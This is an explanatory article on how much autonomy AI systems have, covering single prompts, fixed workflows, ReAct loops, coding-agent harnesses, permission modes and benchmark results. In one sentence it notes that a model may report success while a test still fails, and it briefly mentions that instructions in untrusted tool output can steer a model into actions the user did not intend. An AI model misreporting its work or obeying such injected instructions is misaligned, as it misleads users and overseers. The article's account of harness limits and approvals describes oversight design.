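# How much autonomy AI systems have, from single prompts to self-directed agents, and where deployed products sit

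## Which decisions can a person keep or hand over to an AI system?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Companies can build very different products on the same model. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. A coding assistant may read a company's source code, change it, run the tests and report back an hour later. Some systems start work on a schedule, with nobody present. These products differ in autonomy, which is the extent to which developers and users have set a system up to operate without a person's involvement.

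The label "agent" is a poor guide to how much autonomy a system has. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of the term, which may refer to a system that calls a tool or one that pursues an objective over many steps. OpenAI defines agents by the result, as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether the model directs its own process. It is more informative to ask which decisions a system leaves to people. The five main ones are setting the goal, starting the work, choosing the next step, permitting an action, and deciding that the work is finished.

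Fixing failed tests in a software project involves all five. Programmers keep a project's files in a repository, which records every change. The files include tests, which are short scripts that run a piece of the program and check the result. Suppose three tests fail. A person or an AI system has to find the fault, correct the code and run the tests again.

### The parts of a system

The smallest part is the model call, which is one request to a language model and the text it returns. The text of the request is called the prompt, and it usually contains much more than the user typed. The first prompt in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, contains general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, rules on file and network access, the name of the current folder and, at the end, the user's message (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*).

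A model outputs only text, so it cannot change a repository on its own. It acts through tool calls, which are structured requests for a program to do something, such as run a search or a shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system), and return the result. That program, called the harness, is ordinary software that also sends the model text and enforces limits, which can include refusing a tool call. When a call is refused in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model receives a rejection message and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. Refusing a call in the harness is a more reliable control than an instruction in the prompt, which the model may disregard, because the refused call does not run.

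Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes almost the same repair as the one above, for the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The model first calls a tool to run the tests, and the harness returns output showing three failures. The model then calls tools to read the source file and its test file. With both files in the prompt, it calls tools to make an edit and rerun the tests, which all pass. Its fourth reply reports the fix in a sentence and contains no tool call, so the harness stops and delivers the text to the user.

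That cycle of model calls and tool results is the inner loop, and its best-known form is ReAct. A turn is everything the system does between receiving an instruction and handing control back. Bolin uses the word this way, but Anthropic counts each round trip inside the loop as a turn, so the repair took one turn by Bolin's count and four by Anthropic's. Bolin's sense is better for questions of control because the end of a turn is when the system waits for a person again. According to Bolin, a single turn may include hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic explains that Claude Code users can interrupt partway through, but the loop continues if they don't.

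Each turn is part of an outer loop of setting the goal, starting a turn, judging the result and deciding whether to continue. In ordinary use a person does all of this. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a "like" button. Claude reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and hands the result back. The user then checks it and writes the next prompt. Software can also take over parts of the outer loop, at the trigger or the stop condition. The trigger is whatever starts a turn, whether a person's message, a timer or an event. The stop condition is the rule or judgement that ends the work.

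### The five decisions

**Who sets the goal?** A person usually specifies only part of the outcome the work should reach. "Get the tests to pass" leaves a lot open, including how much other code may change. OpenAI's *Use Codex CLI to automatically fix CI failures* (2025), a recipe for this task, closes some of those gaps with a prompt that tells Codex to find the minimal change that makes all tests pass, implement only that change, and leave unrelated code alone. The model decides whatever the person leaves unspecified, so control of the goal can pass to the system little by little without anyone intending it.

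**Who starts a turn?** A person, an event or a timer can start the same repair. *Fix with Copilot for failing Actions now in Pro, Pro+, and Max* (2026) describes a feature of GitHub, the site where many programmers keep their repositories. A person who sees that an automated job has failed clicks a button, and the Copilot agent investigates, adds a fix to the person's branch (a working copy of the code) and tags them to review it. In OpenAI's recipe, the failure triggers the repair without a click. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026) describes routines that a user configures once and that then run on a schedule, in response to an event, or when another program requests them.

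**Who picks the next step?** Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows from agents. In a workflow, code written in advance sets the order of model and tool calls, while in an agent, the model chooses its next step and its tools as it runs. The trace above came from an agent, since the harness didn't require the model to run the tests before reading the files.

A workflow can do the same repair. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes one with three phases. First, the program has a model narrow down the fault from suspicious files to classes and functions, and then to exact places to edit. The model then writes several candidate patches for those places. Finally, the model writes tests that reproduce the fault, and the program runs them with the project's existing tests and selects the highest-ranked patch. The model does demanding work in each phase, but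 it never decides what happens next.

An agent that chooses to edit a file may still need permission to do it. A product's permission mode determines which actions need approval and whether a person, a fixed rule or a second model gives it. According to Anthropic, the user must approve each file edit or shell command in Claude Code's Manual mode. Another mode allows file edits without the user's approval but still requires it for most commands. In auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into acceptable and risky) reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones without asking the user.

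**Who decides that the work is finished?** In the inner loop, the model decides by replying without a tool call. This judgement may be wrong, as when the model reports success while a test still fails. Other stop conditions depend on something outside that model, such as a script that reruns the tests, a second model that compares the result with a written condition, or a person who reads the change. A cap on rounds or spending ends the work whether or not it is done. Anthropic points out that a limit of two tool-use rounds would have stopped the repair in its trace before the edit.

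In the single-prompt case, a person pastes the code and the error messages from the three failing tests into a chat window and gets a suggested fix.

| Decision | Single prompt | Fixed workflow | Agent working one turn | Agent working until a condition is met | Agent started by a timer or event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the goal | Person | Person | Person | Person, who also writes the condition | Person, in advance |
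| Starts a turn | Person | Person | Person | Person starts the first; the harness starts the rest | Timer or event |
| Picks the next step | Person | Code written in advance | Model | Model | Model |
| Permits an action | Person, who makes each change by hand | The workflow's authors, in advance | Person, or the permission mode the person chose | Person, or the permission mode the person chose | Usually rules or a reviewing model, chosen in advance |
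| Decides that the work is finished | Person | Code, when the last stage has run | Model | A second model, which checks the condition after each turn | Model or test script for each run; a person may still review the result |

The columns show typical arrangements, and real systems mix them. In OpenAI's recipe, for example, a failed test run triggers a job with fixed stages: install the software, run Codex, run the tests again, and, if they pass, open a pull request (a proposed change that waits for someone to accept it into the main code). Codex chooses its own steps within its stage. The recipe is therefore an event-triggered workflow with an agent inside it, and a person reads and merges the pull request at the end.

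### Handing the decisions over separately

Products can let a person hand over one decision in the table and keep the one beside it. Moving from one column to the next therefore doesn't necessarily mean handing over all the same decisions plus one more.

In Claude Code, a user can hand over the decision to keep working separately from the approval of individual actions. With the goal command, the user types a condition, such as that all tests in a certain folder pass. After each turn, a separate model judges from the conversation whether the condition holds. If it doesn't, the harness starts another turn instead of returning control to the user. The command doesn't change the permission mode. Anthropic notes that in Manual mode the agent still asks before any tool call that the user's settings don't already allow. That can include the command that runs the tests, so the agent may stop during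 each turn to wait for approval. Auto mode removes most of these requests but doesn't start new turns, so the work ends when the model first judges it done. A user who wants the agent to work unattended has to set a goal and turn on Auto mode.

What starts a task and what the task may do without approval are also separate decisions. Users of Anthropic's desktop application choose a scheduled task's schedule and permission mode separately, and a user who leaves the mode unchanged gets their usual Claude Code settings, according to Anthropic. A task can therefore start with no one present but still need someone's approval before it acts. A single rating of the task's autonomy would hide where it will wait for approval, which is what the user most needs to know.

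### Autonomy, capability and range of action

People often use "autonomous" to mean "capable", and some definitions encourage this. Lassiter and Bent describe autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which also proposes a numbered scale, instead treats autonomy as a decision developers make about the user's involvement, separate from how well the system performs. This second definition is more useful for comparing products. A coding agent's settings show who approves its commands, but not whether its repairs are good.

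A company can limit an AI system's autonomy even when the system is capable of doing the whole task. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong et al., 2026) describes a system at the oil company ExxonMobil that, when asked to "find and fix data gaps", can locate a gap in drilling sensor data, diagnose the cause and launch the repair. The company still has a person supervise it and approve consequential actions, because a badly judged repair could corrupt other data systems downstream. The company could also restrict the system to recommendations without reassessing what it can do. Zheng and colleagues compare this with employment, where a competent employee may still need approval.

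A system's range of action is the set of things it can read, change or send, and is separate from its autonomy. Feng and colleagues call this range agency and give the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It can do almost nothing, but if it runs in the background all day unsupervised, its autonomy is high. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) describes the reverse, a "supertool" that can alter official records or send formal notices, but only when a person triggers each step.

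Codex has separate controls for what its commands can technically reach (the sandbox mode) and when it must stop and ask (the approval policy). OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists a combination in which Codex can only read files and never asks for approval. With those settings, Codex could study the code behind the three failing tests and explain the fault, but it could not fix it.

Even when controls can be set separately, some combinations are not sensible. Safin and Balta argue that when people are less available to catch errors, a system can work reliably only if its actions are limited to what the model can handle alone. They illustrate this design argument with a sketch but do not quantify the trade-off. OpenAI's revision of its repair recipe is consistent with their argument. The original recipe gave one automated job both the key to OpenAI's service and permission to write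 to the repository. OpenAI has since archived that recipe and directs users to a version that separates writing the patch from publishing it.

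## What can a system do when a person or a fixed program controls every step?

The simplest AI system answers a single prompt, as when someone asks a chatbot to fix three failing tests. The person copies the suggested fix into the file and reruns the tests. If one still fails, they paste the new error into another prompt. The model has only the project information that the person pasted. If the fault is in a file they left out, the model has to guess what that file contains.

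### What reasoning can and can't add

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and users can often set how long this reasoning runs. The reasoning helps when the evidence is already in the prompt. For example, a model can follow a value through the pasted code line by line and find where it goes wrong. But reasoning inside a single call adds no outside information, so it can't reveal a fact missing from both the prompt and the model's training.

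Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, gave 14 reasoning models factual questions without a search tool and varied how long the models reasoned. For most models, accuracy barely changed. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost the same share correctly when it generated more than eight times as many reasoning tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Some models did worse, including gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model. When it reasoned for longer on one set of questions, it gave more wrong answers, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined to answer.

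There is a mathematical reason for this. Write *c* for the prompt, *A* for the correct answer, *M* for the trained model, *T* for the reasoning text and *R* for the final answer. The model generates *T* without consulting anything else, and *R* depends only on *c* and *T*. Each stage can therefore lose information about *A* but can't add any:

*I*(*A*; *R* | *c*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *T* | *c*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *M* | *c*)

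Here *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much information one quantity gives about another for a given prompt. If the last term is close to zero, the model is guessing, however long it reasons. Suppose the model has to give a person's birthday but learned nothing about it in training. With 365 possible answers, Zhao and colleagues' bound puts the error rate at 88% or higher.

The proof covers arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. Most software faults are different, because the code contains the evidence. But a repair can also depend on an arbitrary fact, such as which library version the test machine has installed, and a person or program has to check it.

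A further experiment tested GPT-5 mini on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) about hard-to-find facts, with and without a search tool. With search, more computation raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged.

### One complete tool call

Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* contains a small example of a tool at work. A user asks what the weather is in San Francisco. The developer's program sends the model this question along with a description of one tool. The description consists of a name, a sentence on what the tool does, and a schema, which is a formal list of the inputs it accepts. This tool has one required input, a location written as text. The model replies with a structured request, which in shortened form looks like this:

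`{"name": "get_weather", "input": {"location": "San Francisco, CA"}}`

So far the model has only requested a weather lookup. The harness reads the request, runs the lookup and gets back "15 degrees Celsius, partly cloudy". It then calls the model a second time with the original question, the model's request and the result. The model now has the temperature in its prompt and answers the user in an ordinary sentence. Answering the question took two model calls and one tool call.

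According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model sees a tool's schema and result but never its code. It therefore relies on the harness to return accurate text. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) warned that instructions in untrusted tool output can lead a model to take actions the user didn't intend. It advised developers to have the user confirm any action with real consequences, such as sending an email.

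Even a single tool call involves several choices, and a developer can keep most of them. By default the model chooses whether to call a tool and which one, but OpenAI's *Function calling* describes settings that require at least one call, force a particular call, limit the model to some of the tools, or rule out calls. The model may also choose the inputs. If a user asks about the weather without naming a place, some models reply with a question, while others may fill in a guess such as New York. OpenAI recommends that the model not fill in anything the program already has. For example, if a customer has already picked an order from a menu, the refund tool should take no order number, and the program should supply it so that the model can't refund the wrong order.

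How much the developer controls also depends on who runs the tool. In the weather example, the developer's own program ran the lookup and could have refused. Anthropic runs some other tools, including web search, on its own servers. A single request with web search switched on may therefore start a loop in which the model picks each step, searching and reading results several times before the developer's program receives anything. A limit on the number of rounds eventually pauses the loop. To keep control of every step, the developer has to limit the calls or fix their order.

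### How models came to use tools

Researchers developed the basic methods between 2021 and 2023, using models far weaker than today's. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) connected GPT-3 to a text-only web browser with commands for searching, following links and quoting passages. OpenAI researchers trained the model on about 6,000 recordings of people using the same browser and on people's judgements of which of two answers was better. The model browsed until it issued a command to stop or reached a limit on actions or quoted text. Evaluators preferred the best version's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time.

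*MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) gave the model a smaller role. A router sent each question to a suitable module, such as a calculator, a currency converter or a database, or to a general language model if no module was suitable. In the calculator test, the language model only had to extract the numbers and the operation from the question. After training on single-digit sums, the system added numbers of up to nine digits without error, while GPT-3 alone got about 26% of four-digit additions right. The hard part was passing the right inputs to the tool. A version trained only on digits scored about 16% when the test questions spelled the numbers out as words.

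In both projects, people decided which tool suited which task or showed the model how to use it. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) had a model learn from a few examples when a tool would help. They used GPT-J, which has 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a translator, Wikipedia search and a question-answering system. The model first inserted possible tool calls into ordinary web text. A program ran the calls and kept only those whose results made the following words easier to predict, by a set margin, than either no call or a call without its result. The researchers then trained the model on the text with the calls that were kept.

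Toolformer scored 40.4% on a set of arithmetic word problems, compared with 14.8% with tool calls switched off and 14.0% for GPT-3, which was about 25 times larger. GPT-3 still did better on a set of trivia questions, scoring 65.9% without Wikipedia search, while Toolformer scored 48.8% with it. Toolformer couldn't use one tool's output as another's input or reword a failed search, and the researchers allowed it only one call per question.

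These restrictions no longer apply. In June 2023 OpenAI began offering models trained to recognise when a request needed a tool and to write the call in a standard data format. It later trained o3 and o4-mini to use tools during their reasoning, according to its *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide*. Anthropic publishes schemas for common tools such as a shell and a file editor. It has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with these schemas and reports that Claude uses them more reliably than a developer's own equivalents.

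Developers can also offer the model far more than five tools. Because each tool's description takes up space in the prompt, OpenAI suggests starting a turn with fewer than 20 tools and letting the model search for the rest. OpenAI's *Programmatic tool calling* describes a newer mode in which the model writes a short program that calls several tools and condenses their results.

### Five ways to fix the path in advance

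A developer who wants to make more than one model call without letting the model choose the order can write a workflow. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024) describes five common workflow patterns, which differ in how much of the path the model chooses.

| Pattern | What happens | Who picks the path |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt chaining | Each model call works on the output of the one before, and code can check the output in between | Code |
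| Routing | A model or a simpler classifier sorts the input, and code sends it down the matching branch | The classifier, from a list the developer wrote |
| Parallelization | Several calls run at once, either on separate parts of a task or on the same task, and code combines the outputs | Code |
| Orchestrator-workers | One model divides up the task, gives the parts to other model calls and combines their results | Code fixes the stages; a model chooses the subtasks |
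| Evaluator-optimizer | One call produces a draft, another criticises it, and the cycle repeats | Code fixes the cycle; a model judges whether to repeat it |

A prompt chain for the three failing tests might start with a call that reads the error messages and names the file most likely to contain the fault. Code checks that the file exists and puts its contents into the next prompt. A second call writes a patch, and code applies the patch and runs the tests. If they pass, a third call writes a summary for the reviewer. If they fail, the chain stops and sends the reviewer the log. It won't try a different file unless the developer wrote a branch for that.

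With routing, the first call would sort the failure into one of three categories. A fault in the program goes to the repair chain. An outdated test goes to a person, because changing a test changes what the program has to do. A problem with the test machine goes to a script that reinstalls the software and reruns the tests without a model. The router's choice determines how the failure is handled, but the router can't add a fourth category, and a failure with two causes is treated for only one.

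Routing can save a lot of time. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports figures for Adaptive-RAG, a question-answering system with three procedures that take 0.35, 3.08 and 27.18 seconds per question. Its router sends 9% of questions to the fastest, 53% to the middle one and 38% to the slowest. That averages about 12 seconds per question, less than half the time the slowest procedure takes. To be useful, the router must be fast and accurate. An error either wastes time or gives a hard question too little work.

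### Where workflows shade into agents

Anthropic counts all five patterns as workflows because code written in advance connects the model calls. A prompt chain fits that description clearly enough, but the fit is less clear when a model chooses the subtasks or decides when to stop.

The developer can't know in advance whether an orchestrator repairing the failing tests will send workers to two files or to nine. Anthropic recommends the pattern for this sort of job. *Workflow vs. Agent*, an undated post on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, proposes asking who controls the next action while the system runs. If the orchestrator lists the subtasks once and code carries out the list unchanged, the post treats the system as a workflow that a model wrote for a single task. If the orchestrator reads the workers' results and then adds or drops subtasks, the model is choosing the next step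 and the system is an agent.

*Do More Agents Help?* (2026), a comparison of systems that use several models, makes a similar distinction. It classes a system as fixed if its stages are fixed, even if the system creates workers to suit the task, and puts systems that generate their workflow at run time in a separate category. Even several models with job titles and a shared discussion form a fixed workflow if a developer wrote every branch and stopping rule beforehand.

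The evaluator-optimizer pattern is harder to classify. Code fixes the cycle of writing a patch, reviewing it and writing another, and the reviewing model decides only whether there is another round. *Workflow vs. Agent* doesn't settle whether this is a script or an agent, because it treats a loop with prewritten branches as a script but treats choosing when to stop as a sign of an agent. Describing each decision separately avoids this ambiguity, since code picks the next step and a model decides when the work is finished. The developer of a test-repair system could take the stopping decision away from the model by replacing the review with a test run. The cycle would then repeat until the tests passed or it reached a limit, and a model would choose only the contents of the patch.

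### When a fixed path is worth keeping

A developer who sets the steps in advance can usually predict how many model calls a task will need and roughly what it will cost. Mistakes are also easier to trace. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a developer can inspect the result of each step in a chain and give each step its own prompt or model. If the test-repair chain produces a bad patch, the developer can see whether the first call named the wrong file or the second wrote a poor fix. Anthropic advises using the simplest system that works, which for many applications is a single call with relevant documents and examples in the prompt. It warns that agents cost more and that their errors can compound.

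Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) ran the best direct test of this advice in *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*. They built systems for 19 tasks in areas such as finance, medicine and planning, all using the model DeepSeek-V3.1. For each task, they compared a hand-written workflow, a ReAct loop with the same tools, and a single model call without tools.

| System | Average score (out of 1) | Cost per 100 tasks |
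|---|---|---|
| Hand-written workflow | 0.64 | $0.70 |
| ReAct loop | 0.56 | $1.66 |
| Single call | 0.47 | $0.44 |

The workflow scored higher than the loop on 12 of the 19 tasks, including a set of tax problems where it scored 0.50 to the loop's 0.15. The loop's tool calls often failed because the model got the format or meaning of an input wrong. The loop scored higher on the other seven tasks, including a simulated retail help desk, and the single call beat both on three. With more careful prompts, single calls averaged 0.56, the same as the loop, but they were no use for tasks that needed real tools, and scored zero on a benchmark that required looking things up in medical records.

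The comparison favours workflows somewhat. The researchers spent about six weeks building and tuning their systems, while the loop got the resulting tools but only a default prompt. Part of the workflow's lead therefore reflects what people had learned about each task. The comparison is still realistic for a company that has one task to run thousands of times and can study it first.

A model can also write the workflow in advance. Kumar and colleagues had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, write and revise workflows before the system ran. On eight of the tasks, its workflows built from the hand-made tools averaged 0.69, compared with 0.55 for the researchers' own. The 0.69 is somewhat inflated because the researchers picked each workflow's best version on the same questions they used to score it. Some of the winning programs solved their task in plain code without calling a model. A model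 still does the planning in this method, but a developer can read and test the plan before anyone relies on it.

Results are more even for systems that search a collection of documents to answer questions. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) compared a fixed search pipeline with one in which the model chose its own searches, and neither was better overall. The model-directed version was better at rewording questions to suit the documents. The fixed pipeline was better at picking out the most relevant documents, and in broad or messy subject areas it identified what a user wanted more reliably. The model-directed version cost up to 3.6 times as much.

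In comparisons like these, gains from extra computation can also look like gains from better organisation. A system that makes ten model calls generates more text than one that makes a single call, and the extra text alone may improve its answers. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026) cites an experiment by Tran and Kiela in which a single agent matched or beat several multi-agent arrangements when every system had the same budget of reasoning tokens. Developers should also test parallelization and orchestrator-workers on equal token budgets before paying for them.

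The main argument against fixed paths is that for some tasks nobody can list the paths in advance. The first patch for the failing tests may reveal a second fault that the original error had hidden, or the cause may be a setting in a file that no test mentions. *Kimi-Dev* (2025), which describes a model for software repair, notes that fixed pipelines struggle when a repair needs several rounds of changes. An agent can adapt, but a run often takes tens or hundreds of steps, all of which the model has to keep track of.

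In software repair, the balance between fixed programs and agents has shifted toward agents as models have improved. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source projects. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the fixed Agentless pipeline solved 38.8% and the agent SWE-agent solved 23.2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, solved 52.8% in a minimal loop that left nearly all the organising to the model. These gaps are large, but smaller ones would mean little because the figures come from different sources with different settings.

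Current models do much better still. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which has 642 repair tasks, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved more than 95% in three harnesses. Changing the harness moved their scores by less than two points, while the scores of a weaker model, Inkling, varied by 7.5 points. The benchmark didn't include a fixed pipeline, so it can't show that one would do worse. But a pipeline could add only a few points of accuracy to a loop that already solves 95% of the tasks. For strong models on this kind of work, the main remaining reasons to use a fixed pipeline are cost and predictability.

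A loop can still be the wrong choice for a small, self-contained job. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter model on writing single functions for an existing program. The model scored 66.57 in a plain call and 39.62 as an agent limited to ten steps. Raising the limit to 75 steps raised the agent's score to 63.51, still slightly below the plain call. A 7-billion-parameter version did better in the ten-step loop, scoring 24.51 against 5.85 in a plain call, so developers can't assume a result for one model holds for another.

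Developers can also guide an agent's steps without fixing them in code. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) gave agents the same 12 finance tasks once with brief, vague instructions and once with instructions that named the files and formats to use. The agents passed more checkpoints with the specific instructions, at about the same cost. The gains came mainly on tasks such as working out a client's net worth, while several others, including a year-end tax task, showed no change.

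## How does a ReAct loop work, and what does it leave to the person?

In a workflow, the developer fixes the order of the steps, whereas ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", lets the model choose it. The model writes some reasoning, takes an action, reads the result and then chooses what to do next. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) at Princeton University and Google developed the method in *ReAct* by prompting an existing model. Today's coding agents run a loop with the same structure, although almost every part of it has changed.

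### Thoughts, actions and observations

An agent in this design has a context, which is the record of everything it has seen and done so far. At step *t* the context is

*c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ)

where each *a* is an action and each *o* is an observation, the information that comes back from the environment. The model reads the context and picks its next action from a set *A*, such as searching Wikipedia or opening a drawer in a simulated kitchen. Yao and colleagues enlarged that set:

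*Â* = *A* ∪ *L*

Here *L* is everything the model could write in ordinary language, and an item from *L* is a thought. An action from *A* operates on the environment and produces an observation. A thought doesn't change the environment, so it produces no observation. It is only added to the context, giving *c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, *â*ₜ), which the model reads when it picks its next action. A thought might split a question into parts, note that a search result lacked the answer, or record that the agent is now holding the knife it has to clean.

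The researchers used PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Their prompt included a few worked examples in which people had written out their reasoning alongside their actions. For questions about Wikipedia, the model wrote a thought before each action. For longer tasks with many routine actions, it chose when to write one.

The Wikipedia tasks allowed three actions. `search` returns the first five sentences of an article, or a list of similar titles if no article has that name. `lookup` returns the next sentence on the page that contains a given phrase. `finish` submits an answer and ends the task. In outline, the program is:

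```
context = worked examples + question
repeat up to max_steps times:
    thought, action = model(context)
    if action is finish[answer]:
        return answer
    observation = run(action)
    context = context + thought + action + observation
return no answer
```

One of the worked examples asks whom Matt Groening named the *Simpsons* character Milhouse after.

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
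|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question comes down to whom Milhouse is named after | `search[Milhouse]` | The opening of the article, which describes the character and his creator |
| 2 | The passage doesn't give the namesake, so look for the phrase | `lookup[named after]` | A sentence naming President Richard Nixon, whose middle name was Milhous |
| 3 | The answer is Richard Nixon | `finish[Richard Nixon]` | None |

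The second step, a lookup, follows from what the first observation left out. A different article would have led to a different step, since no code prescribes a lookup after a search.

The model also decides when to stop, using the `finish` action, and it can stop too early. When asked to check the claim that Soyuz was part of the American space program, the model searched for Soyuz and then for the American space program. Neither result mentioned the other subject, so it finished with "not enough info", but the correct verdict was that the claim is false.

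A cap on steps ends the loop if the model never finishes. Yao and colleagues set the cap at seven steps for one set of questions and five for the other, because more steps didn't improve the results. Fewer than 2% of the runs that reached a correct answer used all the allowed steps.

### How ReAct performed in 2022

The researchers compared ReAct with versions of the same prompt that had parts removed. The reasoning-only version, usually called chain of thought, had no actions or observations, and the acting-only version had no thoughts. They tested ReAct and these versions on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, and on FEVER, whose claims a system must label as supported, refuted or impossible to settle.

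| Method | HotpotQA (% exact match) | FEVER (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Reasoning only | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Reasoning only, majority answer of 21 attempts | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Acting only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Best combination of ReAct and reasoning only | 35.1 | 64.6 |
| Best trained systems | 67.5 | 89.5 |

ReAct scored higher than acting alone on both HotpotQA and FEVER, but on HotpotQA it scored lower than reasoning alone and even than answering directly. It also scored far below the trained systems. According to *ReAct*, a Google blog post about the work (Yao and Cao, 2022), those systems had learned from about 140,000 HotpotQA examples and 90,000 FEVER examples.

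To find out why ReAct scored lower than reasoning alone on HotpotQA, the researchers read 200 answers, 100 from each method, half of them wrong. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures with reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. Poor reasoning, which included getting stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions, caused 47% of ReAct's failures, and searches that returned nothing useful caused 23%. The search tool was deliberately weak, so part of ReAct's lower score comes from the tool rather than the loop.

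Combining the two methods helped because they had different weaknesses. The combination that scored best on HotpotQA ran ReAct first and switched to a vote among reasoning-only attempts if ReAct reached its cap. The one that scored best on FEVER started with the vote and switched to ReAct if no answer won at least half of the attempts.

ReAct's advantage was larger on tasks that required many actions. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, an agent has to carry out jobs such as putting a clean knife on a countertop. A game can have more than 50 locations and take an expert more than 50 steps. With the best of six prompts, ReAct completed 71% of 134 games, while the best acting-only prompt completed 45%. BUTLER, an agent trained on about 100,000 expert demonstrations for each type of job, completed 37%. ReAct's average over the six prompts was lower, at 57%, but even its worst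 prompt completed 48%, more than the best acting-only prompt.

In one game, the acting-only agent picked up a knife and tried to clean it at a countertop instead of the sink. The game returned a message that nothing had happened. The agent then walked around the same countertops, trying the same commands, until the run ended. In the same game, the ReAct agent picked up the knife, wrote a thought that it next needed to go to the sink, and completed the task.

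WebShop tests whether an agent can buy a product that meets a written request from a simulated shop with 1.18 million items. ReAct met every requirement in 40.0% of 500 requests, compared with 30.1% for an acting-only agent, about 29% for each of two trained agents, and 59.6% for human experts. One request was for a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon banana chips under $50. The acting-only agent opened the first search result and bought a hundred packs of strawberry banana crisps for $85, while ReAct compared the listings and found the right flavour and pack size.

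These results came from one model. *ReAct Prompting*, the researchers' code page, reports a rerun with GPT-3 that did better on ALFWorld (78.4%) and slightly better on HotpotQA, but worse on FEVER and WebShop. The paper's appendix reports only the two improvements.

A later paper raises a more serious doubt about what the thoughts contributed. Yao and colleagues had tested a version whose thoughts could only restate the goal and the current subgoal, and its best prompt completed 53% of the ALFWorld games. They attributed ReAct's higher score to its freer reasoning. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) varied the prompts further and found that performance depended on how closely the worked examples resembled the test problem, not on mixing thoughts with actions or on what the thoughts contained. Small changes, such as using synonyms, could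 disrupt the results.

This criticism weakens the claim that written thoughts made PaLM a better planner, but it doesn't affect the basic design, in which a model picks an action, reads the result and picks another. It also matters less for current agents, which don't depend on worked examples of the user's task.

### Steering the loop by editing a thought

A person can change what the agent does next by rewriting one of its thoughts, because thoughts are part of the context. Yao and colleagues showed this in an ALFWorld game where the agent had to find a keychain. The agent included a false sentence in its thought at step 17, and the run failed. A person then deleted that sentence and added hints to another thought at step 23, and the agent continued from there and completed the task.

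The person edited two thoughts instead of typing tens of actions, and the model still chose every step. This is a form of control between approving each action and leaving the agent alone. The evidence for it is a single example, and the researchers left a systematic study to future work. This kind of control also depends on a person reading the trace closely enough to spot the false sentence, which is easier in a 30-step game than in a run of several hundred tool calls.

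### What a current loop looks like

Anthropic sells the loop inside Claude Code as the Agent SDK, a software kit that developers can build into their own programs. This loop differs from the 2022 version in most details.

| Part of the loop | ReAct in 2022 | Anthropic's Agent SDK |
|---|---|---|
| How the model learns to request actions | Worked examples in the prompt | Training, plus a description of each tool |
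| Form of a request | A line of text such as `search[Milhouse]` | A structured tool call |
| Reasoning | Thoughts in the style of the examples | Learned in training; the developer can set how much |
| Requests per round | One | One or several |
| Normal ending | The `finish` action | A reply with no tool call |
| Cap | Five or seven steps | None, unless the developer sets one |

The move from prompting to training began in the ReAct experiments. When the researchers trained smaller versions of PaLM on 3,000 successful ReAct runs, the 8-billion-parameter version beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter one. Developers have since also used reinforcement learning, in which they reward a model for reaching a correct result. This strengthens whatever reasoning led to the result, and no person has to write that reasoning out first.

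Before the harness runs each tool call to fix the three failing tests, it checks the call against the developer's permission rules and any hooks, which are code the developer wrote that can block it. Calls that only read, such as opening the source file and its test file, can run at the same time. Edits and shell commands run one after another so they don't conflict.

The loop has no separate `finish` action, so any reply without a tool call, such as a report that the tests pass, returns control to the person.

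A developer can end the turn sooner by capping the rounds of tool use or the spending. The spending cap also covers subagents, which are agents that the main one starts to do part of the job. Anthropic considers an uncapped run fine for a well-defined task but warns that a request like "improve this codebase" can run for a long time, and it recommends a budget for agents in regular use. Its sample script for fixing a failing test suite allows 30 rounds. When a run reaches a cap, the developer's program receives an error instead of a final answer but can resume the session later with a higher limit.

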